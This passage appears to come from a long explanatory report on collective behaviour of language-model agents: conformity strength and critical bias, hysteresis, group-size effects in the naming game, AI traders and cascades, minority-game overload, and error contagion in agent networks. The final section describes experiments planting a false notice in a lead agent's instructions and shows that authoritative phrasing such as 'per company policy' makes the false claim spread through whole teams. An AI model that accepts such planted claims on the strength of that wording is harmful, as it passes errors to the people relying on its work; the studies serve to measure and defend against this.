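Since tanh β(m + h) equals m there, this becomes β(1 − m²) = 1, and the solution on the side of B is m = −√(1 − 1/β). Solving the earlier condition for h and inserting this value gives

critical h = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 the result is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. A group with h = 0.1 can therefore stay stuck, while one with h = 0.4 recovers from any starting point. When β is 1 or less, no metastable state exists, however weak the bias.

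| Conformity strength β | Critical bias h | Chance that an agent with this bias chooses A in an evenly split group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 5 | 0.61 | over 99% |

So with β = 3, a group can stay stuck on B even if each member would choose A nine times out of ten when the others are evenly divided. Asking agents for their opinion under that even split would not reveal the problem.

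De Marzo and colleagues tested the boundary by starting groups with 95 per cent of the agents holding the opinion opposite to their bias, with ten runs for each of 20 pairs of opinions per model. Groups on the metastable side of the boundary mostly kept the opinion they started with, and the others returned to the one they were biased towards. More than 60 per cent of the 100 pairs fell in the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini.

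This is good evidence that measurements of single agents can predict what a group will do, at least for this task. But the task was very simple. The prompt contained no facts or arguments, and the agents had nothing to gain or lose, so the list of opinions was almost the only information they had. Rewording the prompt preserved the shape of the curve but changed β and h enough to move some pairs across the boundary. In groups of up to 500 agents, β stayed about the same or rose while the bias tended to shrink, so larger groups may get stuck more easily.

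De Marzo and colleagues call a group stuck in this way "misaligned", meaning that its opinion contradicts its members' bias. Such a group can still be right if the bias was wrong. The formula treats "cats" versus "dogs", one of the 100 pairs, the same way as a dispute about climate policy.

### Hysteresis

In the metastable region, two groups can have the same members, instructions and surroundings but hold opposite opinions because their histories differ. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. Iron, for example, can stay magnetised after someone takes the magnet away.

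De Marzo and colleagues observed hysteresis in a group of AI agents by gradually shifting outside pressure from one opinion to the other and then back. At the same level of pressure, the group could support either opinion, depending on which way the pressure had been shifting. The group kept its old opinion for some time, then switched abruptly.

Hysteresis here is a property of the group, because the individual agents had no memory. Each one saw only the current list of opinions, and agents chose B at one step because others had supported it at the step before. A mistaken consensus may therefore remain after an operator removes its original cause. The operator might also need to clear the shared record, or have the agents answer again without seeing one another's choices.

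### Do more capable models herd less?

Two of the results so far seem to conflict. Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models herded less. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tended to follow the majority more closely than smaller models from the same family did, though this difference was pronounced in only one of the three families they compared.

Reasoning may explain much of the difference. De Marzo and colleagues turned it off or set it to a minimum in the models that offered it. The most capable models in the song experiment did use reasoning, so its effect is hard to separate from that of general capability. Size alone seems to give little protection in that experiment. Under weak influence, the largest of the three Gemma 3 models, with 27 billion parameters, diverged further than any of the other 12 models. The correlation between its song shares with and without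 counts was 0.34, compared with 0.68 for the version with 12 billion parameters.

A more capable model may also respond differently to minorities and majorities. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), one agent made a decision after hearing from peers, some of which argued for a wrong answer. More capable models stayed fairly accurate while those peers were a minority, but their accuracy fell more sharply once the wrong answer had majority support. A high value of β would produce this pattern, because the curve then has a steep middle and flat ends. Even o4-mini, a reasoning model, became markedly less accurate when three peers argued for the wrong answer.

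Models differ so much in how readily they conform that general rules about capability are of limited use. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in to a majority ranged from 8 to 90 per cent depending on the model. The lowest rate came from a small model with 4 billion parameters, while a related model with 27 billion gave in 39 per cent of the time. An engineer can't assume that a new model will have the same conformity strength as the one it replaces.

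Making models conform less can also make them less likely to accept correct answers from their peers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which models first answered a question alone and then learned that several peers all agreed on a different answer. It measured how often a model kept a correct answer when its peers were wrong, and how often it accepted a correction when they were right. Hashemi and colleagues, who summarise the results, report that measures that improved one generally worsened the other across 23 models. Reasoning improved both, but only on questions whose answers the models could work out for themselves. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) also reports earlier findings that step-by-step reasoning makes models less likely to accept a consensus, whether it is right or wrong.

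This is much the same dilemma as in the smoky room, where people who never copied their neighbours learned nothing from those who had found an exit. The best conformity strength for a group of agents is therefore probably above zero, and it should depend on how often the others are right and whether an agent can check their answers.

### Why the size of a group matters

The number of agents in a group can affect whether it settles on the same answer every time. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* using the naming game, in which randomly paired agents each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they choose the same word and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. According to a summary by NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, nobody tells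 the agents that they belong to a larger group.

To study groups too large to run directly, Flint and colleagues first measured how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible memory. With two words and up to five encounters, there are 1,365 possible memories. They then checked that simulated agents choosing with these probabilities matched the results from groups of actual language-model agents, and used the simulated agents to study the larger groups.

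A single GPT-4o agent had no noticeable initial preference between the words "White" and "African", but in groups of three, 60 per cent of the runs that reached agreement settled on "African". The share rose to 72 per cent with 10 agents, 98 per cent with 100, and nearly all runs with 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain varied from one model and word pair to another. It was two agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for a Qwen model with "Black" and "White".

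Larger groups are more predictable because chance has less effect on them. If agents start by choosing between two words at random, the share choosing either word typically differs from half by about 16 percentage points in a group of 10, but only by 1.6 points in a group of 1,000. A small group may quickly agree on whichever word happens to be ahead. In a large group, the two words start nearly tied, so a slight tendency in how the model responds to mixed experiences can decide the outcome.

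That tendency may differ from the preference of a single agent. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", and very small groups reflected this, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With the words "her" and "his", four models had almost the same initial preferences, yet groups based on two of them settled on "her" and groups based on the other two on "his". Testing one agent or a small group would not have revealed these results. However, for two of the word pairs, large groups of Llama agents often failed to agree.

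The word pairs carry social meaning, but the game gives no reason to prefer either word, so Flint and colleagues make no claim about which outcome is better. A predictable outcome can still be a bad one. A large group might settle on the same wrong answer every time, while a trial with ten agents might reach it in only some runs.

These results differ from those of the song experiment, where outcomes remained unpredictable with 720 agents per world. The difference may come from how long each system keeps past choices. In the song experiment, agents acted one after another and early recommendations stayed in the count permanently, so the choices of the first 30 influenced everyone who followed. In the naming game, agents remember only five encounters, so early accidents are soon forgotten. If this explanation is right, a group should depend less on its first members when the popularity count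 gradually discards old recommendations, just as traces fade in grid models of crowds. Running the song experiment with such a count would test this.

### Traders who ignored the crowd

The economics paper *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) defines an information cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice no longer depends on their private information. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to adopt a product, and each has a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time. Ann's hint is favourable, so she adopts, and so does Bob, whose hint is also favourable. Carol should now adopt even if her hint is unfavourable, because the two earlier choices outweigh it. But the people after her can't infer her hint from her choice, so they are in the same position and the group stops learning. Since the first two hints are both misleading 9 per cent of the time,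 everyone can end up wrong even though each person acted sensibly.

In a market, the price can prevent this, because following early buyers becomes less profitable when they push the price up. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) tested how AI agents behave in such a market by repeating an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009. In the original experiment, 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private signal that was right 70 per cent of the time and could see the earlier trades and the current price. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with agents based on four language models.

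In the first version, the price fully reflected the earlier trades, so traders always did best by following their own signals. The AI agents planned to buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one in 61 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 per cent for the professionals. In the second version, the price responded more slowly, which sometimes made it profitable to follow the crowd. The figures were then 97 per cent for the agents and 51 per cent for the professionals. The agents never herded in either version, while the professionals occasionally did. When the agents in the first version ignored their signals and still traded, they went against the crowd.

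This independence was partly a mistake. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered only its own signal, which gave an expected value of 0.7 × 100 = 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad, so it planned to buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. But the earlier trades also contained information about the asset, which raised the expected value to 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one. The agent should therefore have bought either way.

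Herding can harm a market even when it is profitable for the agents. Hansen and Lee told the agents when herding was the best choice. The agents then herded in 47 per cent of decisions in the second version, and their average expected profit rose about fourfold. In simulations of longer markets with traders who behaved like these agents, the price usually reached the right value sooner, but in a few runs a misleading signal started a cascade that kept the price wrong until the end.

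The agents were also sensitive to details that should not matter. The original experiment used white for a good signal and blue for a bad one. When Hansen and Lee used red for good and green for bad, a quarter of all decisions were exactly the wrong way round. All of these came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made this error every time, an example of a shared fault. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much the same with either set of colours.

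The four experiments gave their agents very different kinds of information:

| Experiment | What agents saw of the others | Their own evidence | What they gained by agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues | Number of recommendations for each song | An assigned taste and the lyrics of four songs | Nothing |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Current opinion of every other agent | None beyond the model's own bias | Nothing |
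| Flint and colleagues | Their partners' choices in the last five encounters | None beyond the model's own bias | Points |
| Hansen and Lee | Earlier trades and the current price | A signal with a stated accuracy | Nothing directly |

The price cannot fully explain why the traders did not herd. In a third version, Hansen and Lee fixed the price at 50, so following the crowd cost nothing extra, and the agents still followed their own signals more than 99 per cent of the time. A more likely reason is that the instructions stated how accurate the signal was, so a model could calculate an answer without considering the other agents. Agents in the other experiments were not given this figure. Researchers could test this explanation by replacing the stated accuracy with a vague hint in the same trading task.

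Real trading agents may receive both kinds of information. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, contrasts the Federal Reserve result with Fin-Bias, a study in which models copied financial analysts' ratings from their prompts. According to the survey, nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

### The measured curve and the follow weight

The curve of De Marzo and colleagues and the follow weight p in the escape model both weigh an individual's own judgement against that of the group. They can be compared directly if everyone moves in one of two opposite directions. A pedestrian with follow weight p then turns round when the majority of neighbours heading the other way, measured on the same scale as m, exceeds

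(1 − p)/p

For p = 0.8, the pedestrian turns when the majority heading the other way reaches 0.25, which means 62.5 per cent of the neighbours. On the curve, an agent becomes more likely to choose B than A when the majority for B exceeds h, so a follow weight of 0.8 gives the same threshold as a bias of 0.25. But the pedestrian always turns at the threshold, whereas the agent only becomes more likely to switch. How quickly that probability rises depends on β, which has no counterpart in the crowd formula.

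The evidence for the two rules also differs. Helbing and colleagues tried different values of p in a simulation but did not measure how far people in smoke copy one another. De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and h from the answers of the models they were describing. Such measurements are much easier with language models than with people, because an experimenter can ask the same model the same question repeatedly and change only the majority it sees.

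The curve describes only choices between two options by agents that see the whole group and remember nothing. Once agents have memories, two numbers may not be enough to predict a group's behavior. Flint and colleagues compared their results with a simpler naming game in which each agent had a fixed bias. That model predicted that groups would strengthen an existing preference, but not that they could create or reverse one. Those effects appeared only in simulations that used the probabilities for all 1,365 possible memories. The curve also covers only opinions, but agents can copy one another's conduct too, including cheating.

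## Experiments in which AI agents compete for limited capacity

Charging stations and computing services get worse as more agents use them, unlike songs, which stay the same however many agents recommend them. Each agent therefore does better by choosing what the others avoid. Agents that reason alike can make the same choice and get in one another's way, even if none of them copies another.

### The El Farol problem and the minority game

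The standard model of competition for limited capacity is the El Farol bar problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe that used to have Irish music on Thursdays. In the version on the online course site Complexity Explorer, about 100 people wanted to go, but only about 60 fitted in comfortably. Everyone decides at the same time, and going is worthwhile only if no more than 60 people turn up. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) used the problem to argue that people cannot solve such problems by pure deduction, because any prediction that everyone shares turns out to be wrong. If they all expect an empty bar, all 100 go, and if they all expect a full one, nobody does.

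Challet and Zhang's 1997 paper *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* reduced the problem to the minority game. Players choose one of two sides knowing only the past results, and those on the less crowded side win.

Both games resemble a room with two exits, where a door is worth choosing only if few others choose it. In the smoky room, when people strongly copied each other, they jammed one door and left the other largely unused. The games are harsher than a real exit because everyone on the crowded side loses the round, while people at a jammed door usually get out later.

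Pedestrians also have the advantage of seeing different parts of the crowd. *An agent-based simulation model of pedestrian evacuation based on Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (Wang, Ge and Comber, 2022) describes simulated pedestrians who predicted how congested their next step would be and steered away from the crowd. Evacuation was faster on average when more of them did this. AI agents that all read the same figures may instead all avoid the same crowd and form a new one.

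*The Coordination Gap* (2026) cites experiments in which people decided whether to enter a market with limited room. The number who entered came close to the efficient level, although individual players were hard to predict.

### Random choice as a baseline

Agents that cannot communicate have a simple strategy available. Each one requests access with a probability equal to the capacity ratio, C/N. With 100 agents and 60 places, each requests with a probability of 0.6, so average demand matches capacity. Actual demand varies around this average:

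variance of demand = C × (1 − C/N) × [1 + (N − 1) × correlation]

The factor in square brackets is the same as for correlated errors, with requests in place of errors. If the correlation is zero, the standard deviation of attendance at the bar is about 5 people. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 16.

This baseline still overloads the resource in 31.25 per cent of rounds on average. With four agents and two places, each agent requests a place half the time, and overload occurs when three or four request one together. A lower request probability would make overload rarer but leave more capacity unused.

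### Larger models that overloaded more often

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* compared language models with this baseline in groups of three or four agents, over 30 to 100 rounds. The agents knew the capacity, the number of players, and the demand in recent rounds. An agent gained a point if it requested access and demand stayed within capacity, or if it held back and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point.

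With four agents and two places, the larger commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds. The smaller ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8 per cent.

Both figures are well above the baseline's 31.25 per cent, but the baseline is designed to match demand to capacity, while the agents were told to collect points. If all four request half the time, an agent that requests wins when at most one of the other three does, which happens in 50 per cent of rounds, while an agent that holds back wins only when all three others request, which happens in 12.5 per cent. Each agent therefore gains by requesting more often, until they all request with a probability of about 0.65 and overload the resource in about 57 per cent of rounds. So the smaller models did about as well as independent, self-interested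 players, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

The paper's explanation is that similar reasoning synchronises the agents' requests. Its own data suggest a simpler cause, at least for groups of three agents with one place. All the agents in such a group had the same personality:

| Personality in the prompt | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Optimist | 89% |
| Trend-follower | 81% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
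| Risk-averse | 25% |
| Random baseline (calculated) | 25.9% |

All four groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98 on the paper's measure of diversity, which runs from 1 for identical behaviour to 3 for uncorrelated agents. The measure treats an agent that always requests as uncorrelated with the others, so it overstates the agents' independence. Still, the high overload seems to come mainly from agents requesting too often, and less from their requesting at the same moments. Small random variations in the agents' behaviour do little to correct optimism that they all share.

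About a quarter of the agents in the study failed in the opposite way, by rarely requesting anything. Their longest spell without access averaged 73.5 rounds. An alarm that reacts only to overload would not detect this failure.

The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak evidence about capability. The 43 runs varied group size, capacity, personalities and the method of adding randomness at the same time, and the paper gives no margins of error for the two overload rates. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* reports contrary evidence for pairs of agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did better than the game-theoretic benchmark in nearly all two-player games, while several smaller models came close to the worst possible result when players had to choose different actions. That study did not test the two stronger models in larger groups, where most of the smaller models did poorly.

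### Seven small models and the capacity ratio

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven agents that ran language models with 124 million to 410 million parameters, small enough for a phone or a car. Capacity ranged from 1 to 6, and each run lasted 500 rounds.

The language model has a narrow task in this experiment. It reads recent demand as a row of digits, such as 3, 1, 2, 4, and predicts the next one. A program outside the model then adds up the probabilities of all the numbers that would fit within the capacity. The result is the estimated chance that there will be room. The program combines this estimate with the agent's disposition, a number from 0 to 1:

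chance of requesting = disposition × estimate + (1 − disposition) × (1 − estimate)

If the estimate is 0.8, an agent with a disposition of 1 requests with probability 0.8, and an agent with a disposition of 0 does the opposite, requesting with probability 0.2. Learning changes an agent's disposition but not the language model.

Johnson compared five arrangements: independent random choice with probability C/N (capacity divided by the number of agents), identical models that learn, different models that do not learn, different models that learn, and different models that learn and form groups. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, model diversity and learning led to more overload than random choice did. When capacity was above that level, the different models that learned produced almost no overload.

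With 15 agents, grouping lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity ratio of 0.40 but raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67. The outside program, rather than the language models, formed the groups. It assigned agents to groups with similar dispositions and moved them when their loyalty fell too low. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups by themselves.

Simple arithmetic may explain much of the change at a ratio of 0.5. The agents' starting dispositions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If their models make similar estimates, the formula gives an average chance of requesting of one half, whatever those estimates are. Average demand is then 3.5, whether there is room for one agent or six. The following overload rates are calculated for seven independent agents without any language model:

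| Capacity C | Capacity ratio C/N | Each agent requests with probability C/N | Each agent flips a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coins also do worse than the baseline below a ratio of 0.5 and better above it. With a capacity of 1, they overload the resource in 94 per cent of rounds, close to the 91.5 per cent that Johnson measured for agents with grouping. Johnson reports that demand from the grouped agents stayed around 3 or 4 even when more places were available, so at high capacity they seldom overloaded the resource but left some places unused. The threshold of 0.5 may therefore reflect the dispositions chosen for the experiment, and agents that request more often would probably have a higher threshold.

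The winner under scarcity, random choice with probability C/N, also used two numbers that the language-model agents didn't know, the capacity C and the number of agents N. Johnson advises that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical, cheap software, which works if the software contains the right probability and each car draws its own random number. Without random draws, seven identical cars with the same information would all go to the stations or all stay away.

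### The share at which a better model loses its advantage

A model that predicts the crowd well is most useful when few competitors have it. Chong and colleagues studied this in a minority game with 11 agents, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest running the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw the last three winning sides and its own recent results, wrote a short rationale, and chose a side. Winners gained a point and losers lost one.

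Their theory starts with a slight habit among the weaker agents. Suppose they choose side A with a probability of ½ + ε. The stronger agents notice this and choose side B with a probability of q. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choices are

weaker agent: (½ + ε) − (½ − ε) = 2ε

stronger agent: (1 − q) − q = −(2q − 1)

When the stronger agents make up a share f of the group, the average over everyone is

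2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f

As long as this is positive, A is the crowded side and the stronger agents tend to win on B. Their advantage vanishes when the expression reaches zero, which happens at

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

For ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, this gives 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. In a group of 100, the 75 weaker agents would split 45 to 30 in favour of A and the 25 stronger ones 20 to 5 in favour of B, leaving 50 agents on each side.

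Above this share, the stronger agents keep an advantage of 2ε/f points per round over the weaker agents if they spread themselves over both sides as well as possible. If they all keep following the same rule, B becomes the crowded side and they lose. Chong and colleagues call this crowding herding, but the agents don't copy one another. They choose the same side because they apply the same rule to the same record, which is closer to a shared fault.

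The measured advantage was close to the prediction for agents that follow the same rule:

| Gemini 3.1 Pro agents out of 11 | Share f | Measured advantage | Predicted if they follow one rule | Predicted if they spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | 0.55 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

Chong and colleagues estimated ε as 0.039 from groups with only the weaker model and q as 0.737 from groups with one stronger agent. With these values, the formula predicts that the advantage vanishes at a share of 0.14, and they measured about 0.13. This agreement is only weak support for the formula, because with so few rounds the prediction could have fallen anywhere between 0.07 and 0.25. The advantage of a single stronger agent is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.13. That agent lost points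 on average, though fewer than its competitors.

The reversal at a share of 0.55 is clearer, since the stronger agents did worse in both runs. But it is weak evidence of whether they could predict the crowd, because six agents out of 11 that act together are the majority whichever side they choose. A shared rule that ignored the weaker agents would have produced a disadvantage of 0.28, close to the measured 0.33.

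When all 11 agents ran the stronger model, they lost an average of 0.40 points per round, compared with 0.26 for groups of the weaker model. Eleven agents deciding by fair coin flips would lose about 0.25, so the weaker model did about as well as chance and the stronger one did worse.

### Private random numbers

If agents collide because they follow the same rule, some private randomness should make their choices differ. Chong and colleagues therefore repeated the games with an extra line in each agent's prompt containing a random number between 0 and 1. No other player could see the number, and the agent could use or ignore it.

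The numbers reduced the correlation between the stronger agents' choices from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six, but hardly changed it when there were three. The stronger agents did not regain their advantage. When there was only one, it lost its small lead, which went from +0.11 to −0.04. With six, their disadvantage shrank to 0.24, but this figure comes from only one run.

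One reason is that the agents made little use of the numbers. An agent could have turned its number into a coin flip by choosing A whenever the number was below one half. The stronger agents' choices matched this rule 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, as expected if about one choice in six followed the number.

The right amount of randomness also depends on how many agents share the model. In the theory, the stronger agents keep their advantage only if they replace more than this fraction of their choices with coin flips:

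1 − 2ε(1 − f) / [(2q − 1)f]

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the fraction of choices that users of the better model must replace to avoid losing is zero when their share is 0.25, two thirds when it is 0.5, and 92 per cent when it is 0.8. When almost every agent has the better model, its users can avoid losing only by ignoring nearly all its recommendations. An agent would have to know the share to choose the right fraction. Replacing a fixed half of all choices would only raise the share at which the advantage reverses from 0.25 to 0.4.

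The experiment therefore shows that a random number in the prompt is a poor remedy, but it doesn't rule out randomness that the surrounding program enforces. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* recommends letting a language model set the probability of a request and leaving the random draw to ordinary code, though the probability still has to be right. In some of that study's runs, the program reversed 15 per cent of decisions at random, so an agent that always decided to request access would still do so 85 per cent of the time.

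### Two roads and one warning

A shared forecast can also lead agents to make the same choice. In the road experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads in each round. Travel time was 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of agents on the road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip.

When the agents received a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average journey took 64 minutes. Adding a one-sentence warning that many drivers might follow the tip raised the average to 95 minutes, and about 96 per cent of the agents then used the same road. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its journey from 95 to 26 minutes by switching. Hardly any did, apparently because each expected the others to switch, and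 the groups were still stuck in this pattern after 100 rounds.

This failure looks like herding from the outside, but the agents ended up together because they all tried to avoid a crowd that never formed.

The effect varied considerably between models. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini did better when it reasoned before choosing, averaging 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck even with the tip alone and averaged 92 minutes, so neither reasoning nor a newer model is reliable protection.

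Groups of 20 people averaged 62 minutes with the same warning, which is what independent coin flips would give. Throughout the session, some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it. In a comparable test with GPT-5.4 mini, 98 of 100 agents followed the tip in fewer than a tenth of rounds.

In mixed groups, people learned to use the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents averaged 80. The group average of 71 minutes doesn't show this difference, which would matter to anyone using one of the agents.

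Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. When 5 of 20 agents received the warning and the rest saw the previous day's travel times, travel time averaged 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody received the warning and 95 when everyone did. The agents were still copies of one model, but they no longer had the same information.

### Whether variety helps

Johnson's result that different models cause more overload under scarcity seems to contradict the experiments in which similar agents collide. Part of the conflict arises because the comparison is with a random baseline, in which all agents run the same program but each makes its own draw, so their choices are independent. Among the agents that learned, Johnson found that identical models did worse under scarcity than different ones. Overload depends on whether the agents' choices differ, and identical programs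 can make different choices through separate random draws.

Average demand explains the rest of the conflict. Suppose seven agents each request a place half the time, so that average demand is 3.5 places. If they choose independently, they overload a resource with two places in 77 per cent of rounds and one with five places in 6 per cent. If all seven follow a single coin toss, they overload either resource in 50 per cent of rounds. Variety therefore makes overload more frequent when average demand is above capacity and much rarer when it is below.

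The size of an overload also matters. When the single coin causes an overload, it sends all seven agents at once, whereas independent agents usually exceed the capacity by less. For an electricity grid, one large overload may be worse than several small ones. An operator should first bring average demand below capacity and then make the agents' choices less alike.

One way to get agents to make different choices is to use different models, although Ross and colleagues found that models from different companies often make correlated choices. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asking a model to list many valid answers and pick one at random also helped when the players needed to differ. The two-road experiment has not yet been run with a mix of models.

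### What small groups cannot show

The groups in these experiments had between 3 and 50 agents, and the effect of correlation can be hard to detect in a small group. Suppose each agent requests access with a probability of 0.45 and there is room for half of them. Ten independent agents would overload the resource in 26 per cent of rounds. With a correlation of 0.2 between their requests, a standard statistical model gives 36 per cent, a difference that a short trial could easily miss. With 1,000 agents, the overload rate is less than 0.1 per cent without correlation and about 41 per cent with it. The gap is wider because only the independent part of the variation in requests cancels out in a large group, as happens when errors are averaged.

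The length of the shared record may also matter. Three past results allow eight histories, which is many for 11 agents but very few for 1,000. *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* reports that simple programmed players enter a "maladaptive phase" when there are too few possible histories for the number of players. Their strategies then contain nothing that helps predict the next winning side. Nobody knows whether language models would behave the same way, but a trial with 11 agents cannot rule it out.

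Real deployments also differ from a game in which everyone chooses at once. A service can queue requests, raise its price or reserve places, and agents can ask for different amounts. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a test closer to these conditions. Agents request shares of a common computing budget, and a rule cuts their allocations when the total exceeds 20 units.

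Communication could help agents take turns, but it may also give them other reasons to gather. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 agents around a simulated bar with a threshold of 60 per cent. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, these agents talked to one another and formed social groups, and attendance hovered slightly above the threshold. Takata and colleagues conclude that the agents balanced the rules of the game against social preferences learned in training. This result may not apply to agents built to request computing power, which may have no such preferences.

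## How errors and cheating spread from agent to agent

An error can travel through a group even if no agent follows a majority or competes for anything. It is enough that agents build on one another's work, as in the invented example from Reid and colleagues, where three agents acted on a misread sales forecast. The simplest case is a chain in which nobody checks anything. If each step has a 2 per cent chance of introducing an error, and one error spoils the result, the chance that a chain of 20 steps fails is

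1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33

A third of all runs fail, although each agent is right 98 per cent of the time. A checker that catches three quarters of the errors lowers the error rate per step from 2 to 0.5 per cent, and the share of runs that fail to just under 10 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to agents that work on separate parts of a job, if one wrong part makes the whole job fail. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that n unchecked agents with independent errors are at most n times as likely to fail as one agent. In the example, the factor is 16.6. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that, compared with a single agent, errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in real teams whose agents worked independently and 4.4 in teams with a central coordinator. However, this factor did not significantly predict how well the teams performed.

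### When one error causes several more

In a chain, each output goes to one agent. If it goes to several, an error can branch. Let R be the number of further agents that each faulty agent misleads on average. The first one misleads R others, those mislead R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average number of faulty agents, including the first, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

The average outbreak reaches 5 agents for R = 0.8 and 20 for R = 0.95. Most outbreaks are smaller than this because a few large ones raise the average. With R = 0.95 and random variation that follows a Poisson distribution, 39 per cent stop at the first agent. When R is above 1, the average has no limit and the error can spread through most of the group, but it can also die out early by chance, which happens about 42 per cent of the time at R = 1.5.

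Epidemiologists use the same number for diseases. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, apply it to a false claim that passes between agents. In the simplest version of their model,

R = chance that a recipient adopts the claim × exposure per link × links per agent

More links help an error spread, but they also let agents compare answers. Suppose 32 agents are each right 65 per cent of the time, and each takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours'. An agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90 per cent of the time. With 16 neighbours and an exposure of 0.12 per link, R is 0.64 if a third of recipients adopt a false claim, and 1.28 if two thirds do. In the second case, no network of these agents is both 90 per cent reliable and safe from outbreaks. The calculation assumes that agents err independently, so extra links probably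 improve accuracy less for real language models.

Groups this small have no sharp threshold at R = 1. In simulations by Niu and colleagues, the claim reached at least 7 of 32 agents in 5 per cent of runs at R = 0.64, and this share rose gradually to 20 per cent at R = 1.2.

They also ran an experiment with six copies of Grok 4.3. The number of agents that the first one misled (R) rose from 0.67 to 1.33 and 1.67 as the links per agent increased from two to four and five. This result follows almost entirely from the design. The prompt stated how reliable each source was, the agents followed those figures in all 420 decisions, and only two of the six had information less reliable than the false claim. The claim therefore stopped at a third of the other agents even when R was 1.67, because an outbreak grows only while there are agents left to mislead.

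### One planted error in a team

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how errors spread in more realistic teams of agents, built with six widely used software frameworks. The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

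In teams where a central agent directs the others, an error planted in the central agent reached every agent, while an error planted in one of the workers reached 9.7 per cent of agents in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other.

The wording of a message mattered at least as much. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message in the LangChain framework, it ended up in the final result in at most 3.3 per cent of runs. When they added an authoritative phrase such as "per company policy", it did so in 85 to 97 per cent. The same agents with the same links can therefore have a low R for one message and a high R for another.

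Studies that compare network shapes disagree about which is safest:

| Study | Planted fault | Most affected | Least affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One agent whose work contains errors | Chains (loss of 23.7 points out of 100) | Teams with a higher-level agent (5.5 points) |
| Shen and colleagues | One agent that gives a wrong answer | Fully connected teams | Chains |
| Chataigner and colleagues | One or more biased answers | Chains and rings | Fully connected and nearly fully connected teams |

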